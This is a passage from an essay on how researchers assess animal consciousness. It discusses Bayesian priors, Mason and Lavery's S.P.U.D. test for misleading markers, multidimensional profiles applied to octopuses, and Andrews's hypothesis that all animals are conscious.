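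Weighting the stances equally also favors some theories over others. Two of the stances are versions of recurrent processing theory, so together they get twice the weight of global workspace theory. Unlimited associative learning gets none, because the researchers have not yet added it.

The results depend much more on the prior. For humans, a prior of 0.5 gives the model a final probability of consciousness of 0.95, and a prior of 0.9 gives near certainty. Shiller and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that chickens have about a 50% chance of being conscious. They are more confident in the direction and strength of the evidence, which they estimate is about 4.6 times as likely if chickens are conscious as if they are not. The figure for humans is about 28. With a prior of 0.01, the evidence for chickens raises the probability that they are conscious to only about 0.04.

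Even these ratios may be too extreme, because the model treats related indicators as independent and so may count some evidence twice. When the researchers used fewer categories of evidential strength, the results pointed the same way but were more moderate. They also judge the model partly by whether it gives sensible answers for familiar cases, including humans and chickens. This is reasonable for humans but less so for chickens, because people who deny that chickens are conscious will disagree about which answers are sensible.

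A commenter on the forum post *If AIs are conscious, then they likely deserve moral consideration* makes a related complaint about Bob Fischer's book on comparing welfare across species. The book gives 30% credence to a neurophysiological model, 10% to a model on which species are equal, and 60% to a simple additive model, and apparently discusses these weights in about one line. The commenter thinks people make mistakes when they guess weights without looking at the results. This is a good reason to check the results, but a researcher who lowered the weight of the higher-order stance because 0.20 seemed too low for a chicken could not then present the new total as evidence about chickens.

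### Discarding what spinal cords and sleeping people can do

Researchers could discard a weak criterion instead of deciding how much it should count. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, Mason and Lavery (2022) propose a test for which criteria to discard. They call a response a "red herring" if it also occurs in any of four kinds of subject that they take to have no experience, or no experience of the stimulus in question. These "S.P.U.D. subjects" are spines, plants and protozoa, unaware humans, and decerebrate animals, which have lost the cerebrum, including the cortex and the structures directly beneath it.

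| Subject | Example of what it can do | What the test assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Plants and protozoa | A mimosa sprayed with a local anaesthetic reacts less to a lit match | Consciousness requires a nervous system |
| Spinal cords cut off from the brain | A rat's cord learns to hold a leg up to avoid shocks | Animals with brains need them to be conscious |
| Decerebrate mammals and birds | Injured rats cry out, and lick or bite the wound | Mammals and birds need a cerebrum to be conscious |
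| Unaware humans | People learn to associate a shock with an image they say they can't see | What people do while unaware of a stimulus doesn't require consciousness |

Withdrawal from harm, apparent emotion, telling stimuli apart and simple associative learning all fail the test, as do some abilities that other researchers regard as promising. Decerebrate guinea pigs and sleeping people have shown trace conditioning. Decerebrate cats learned that one tone predicted a shock and another did not, and they learned the reverse after experimenters switched the tones, although they learned slowly. Mason and Lavery accept that learning the length of the gap between the stimuli in trace conditioning may still require awareness.

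Applying the test strictly to the LSE criteria would lower the scores considerably. Spinal cords receive signals from nociceptors, morphine weakens their reflexes, and they can learn to associate a cue with a shock, so the first, fourth and seventh criteria would no longer count. The sixth probably wouldn't either, because decerebrate rats turn to the site of an injury and lick it. Octopuses would then meet three criteria instead of seven, and true crabs one instead of five. Even the eighth criterion, which the LSE authors found particularly compelling, could be challenged. In one study, former opioid addicts pressed a lever for doses of morphine so small that they said they felt nothing. But the experimenters had told them what the lever was for, so the study does not show that anyone can learn to seek out a painkiller without feeling its effect.

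This use of the test seems too strict. A behaviour that a spinal cord can produce without experience does not guarantee experience, but it can still be evidence of it. If 90% of conscious species tended their wounds and only 45% of other species did, learning that a species tends its wounds would double the odds that it is conscious. Mason and Lavery are right that such evidence won't convince a sceptic, but someone who wants to estimate a probability should give it a small weight instead of none.

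The test also assumes some answers to the question it is meant to help with. The third assumption is the most controversial, and Mason and Lavery acknowledge that not everyone accepts it. In some experiments, decerebrate rats keep much of the midbrain, so on Merker's theory they might feel the wounds they lick. Their licking would then be evidence of pain, and the test would be wrong to reject it as a marker. The fourth assumption depends on people's reports and raises Browning and Veit's worry that what conscious beings do unconsciously may differ from what nonconscious animals can do. The test is most persuasive when a response occurs in all four kinds of subject, because anyone who wanted to keep that response as a marker would have to reject all four assumptions.

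Mason and Lavery think other abilities are more likely to require experience. One is working memory. People with blindsight can open their hand to the right width to grasp an object they say they can't see, but not if they have to wait two seconds after it is shown. Another is learning an arbitrary action to get a reward, which S.P.U.D. subjects have not convincingly done. The remaining candidates are reporting one's own state and higher abilities such as remembering particular events.

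Even a good marker may be evidence of only one kind of experience. An animal that recognises itself in a mirror probably has some visual experience, but this doesn't show whether it feels pain. People can lack either conscious sight or the ability to feel pain and still have the other. A single score for consciousness would hide such differences.

### An octopus's profile

Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton proposed in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (2020) that researchers describe each species with a profile instead of placing it on one scale. They distinguished five dimensions along which experience can vary. Here they are with some of the evidence one might consider for an octopus:

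| Dimension | What varies | Evidence about an octopus |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | how much detail each sense provides | good eyesight, apparently without colour; suckers that taste what they touch |
| Evaluative richness | how many ways things can feel good or bad, and how finely they differ | avoids a chamber where it was injured |
| Unity | whether experiences at one time belong to a single perspective | more than half of its neurons are in its arms, and even a severed arm pulls away from a pinch |
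| Temporality | how far experience connects one moment with the next | returns home directly and seems to avoid places where it has recently hunted |
| Selfhood | awareness of oneself as distinct from the world | little clear evidence |

The profile raises questions that a single score would not. If an octopus's arms act partly on their own, does it have one field of experience, or a central one with several smaller ones around it? Octopuses might have richer experience of touch than crows but less unified experience overall. Neither species would then be "more conscious" than the other, and researchers could describe the difference without weighing touch against unity.

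However, a profile describes what an animal's experience is like if it has any. As blindsight shows, being good at telling shapes apart does not guarantee any visual experience, let alone a rich one. A cleaning robot could do well on some of these measures, since it combines several sensors in one map and keeps track of where it has been. For both the robot and the octopus, we need some other reason to think that they have experiences before we can read their results as descriptions of experience, though the case that the octopus has experiences is much better.

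Leonard Dung and Albert Newen tried to address both questions in *Profiles of animal consciousness* (2023). Their *two-tier account* assigns testable cognitive abilities to each of ten dimensions. The dimensions cover both what an animal experiences and how it processes that content, for instance by learning, reasoning or abstraction. Dung and Newen separate strong indicators that an animal is conscious at all from weak ones, then combine the evidence from each dimension into a profile of the species.

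Under the two-tier account, a researcher assessing an octopus would first ask whether any of its abilities are strong indicators of consciousness, and only then use its other abilities to fill in the profile. This order is sensible, but calling an indicator strong gives it a high weight, so the account still needs a reason for choosing some indicators over others. If flexible learning is a strong indicator and wound-tending a weak one, most of the evidence that the octopus is conscious comes from its learning. Someone who suspects that learning can be just as flexible without experience will reject the assessment at the first step.

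### Starting from the assumption that all animals are conscious

Kristin Andrews thinks that researchers should stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious. In "All animals are conscious" (2024), she points out that even the nematode worm has some of the markers. Researchers could then accept that the worm is conscious, reject the particular markers it has, or reject the whole method. Andrews rejects the method, because she thinks researchers need a secure theory of consciousness to determine which animals are conscious. Until they have one, she proposes that they adopt the working hypothesis that all animals are conscious and investigate *how* they are conscious. She expects this to help produce the theory, since researchers would study a much wider range of species.

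Her proposal would make profiles much easier to use because it removes the question of whether there is any experience to describe. It also corrects an imbalance, since researchers have often assumed that an animal is not conscious until proven otherwise, and that default needs as much justification as hers.

A critic can reply that a working hypothesis should be open to refutation, and it is unclear what would refute this one. To discover that nematodes are not conscious, researchers would need a reliable sign that consciousness is absent, and nobody has one. Andrews could answer that the eventual theory would provide one. But if researchers build the theory from studies of worms they assumed were conscious, it may count worms as conscious only because of that assumption.

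It is also unclear why the hypothesis should cover all animals and nothing else. Sponges are animals, but they have no neurons. Excluding them requires a view about what nervous systems contribute to consciousness, but if the hypothesis includes them, it is hard to see why it should exclude plants.

The proposal also conflicts with how some assessments treat negative results. The 2021 LSE report advises against automatically assuming sentience in animals that researchers have repeatedly and carefully investigated without finding convincing evidence of it. If someone treated Andrews's hypothesis as a prior probability of 0.99, evidence ten times as likely in a nonconscious animal as in a conscious one would only lower it to about 0.91. Andrews can avoid this result by saying that she is recommending a research strategy, not a degree of belief, but then a legislator can't use the hypothesis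 to judge how likely it is that a worm can suffer.

Legislators may not need to assume that fish are sentient in order to protect them. Mason and Lavery aren't convinced that there is strong evidence of sentience in fish, but they treat fish as if they were sentient, both personally and in their research. They think the possibility of suffering is enough to justify protecting fish from harm.

The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which Andrews helped to organise with Birch and the philosopher Jeff Sebo in April 2024, takes a similar approach to a much larger group of animals. It reports "strong scientific support" for attributing conscious experience to other mammals and to birds and, as a lower grade, "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including at least cephalopods, decapods and insects. The signatories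 say it is irresponsible to ignore that possibility in decisions that affect the animal.

The earlier Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness (2012) named octopuses alongside mammals and birds as animals with the neurological basis for conscious experience. The New York declaration is more cautious about octopuses but covers far more species. It puts octopuses and insects in the same grade, so people who rank the two differently can sign it. Someone who shared Muehlhauser's view that insects are unlikely to be conscious could also sign it, because an unlikely possibility can still be a realistic one. The declaration does not specify how probable consciousness has to be to count as a realistic possibility, or how much a farmer or a fishing crew should give up because of it.
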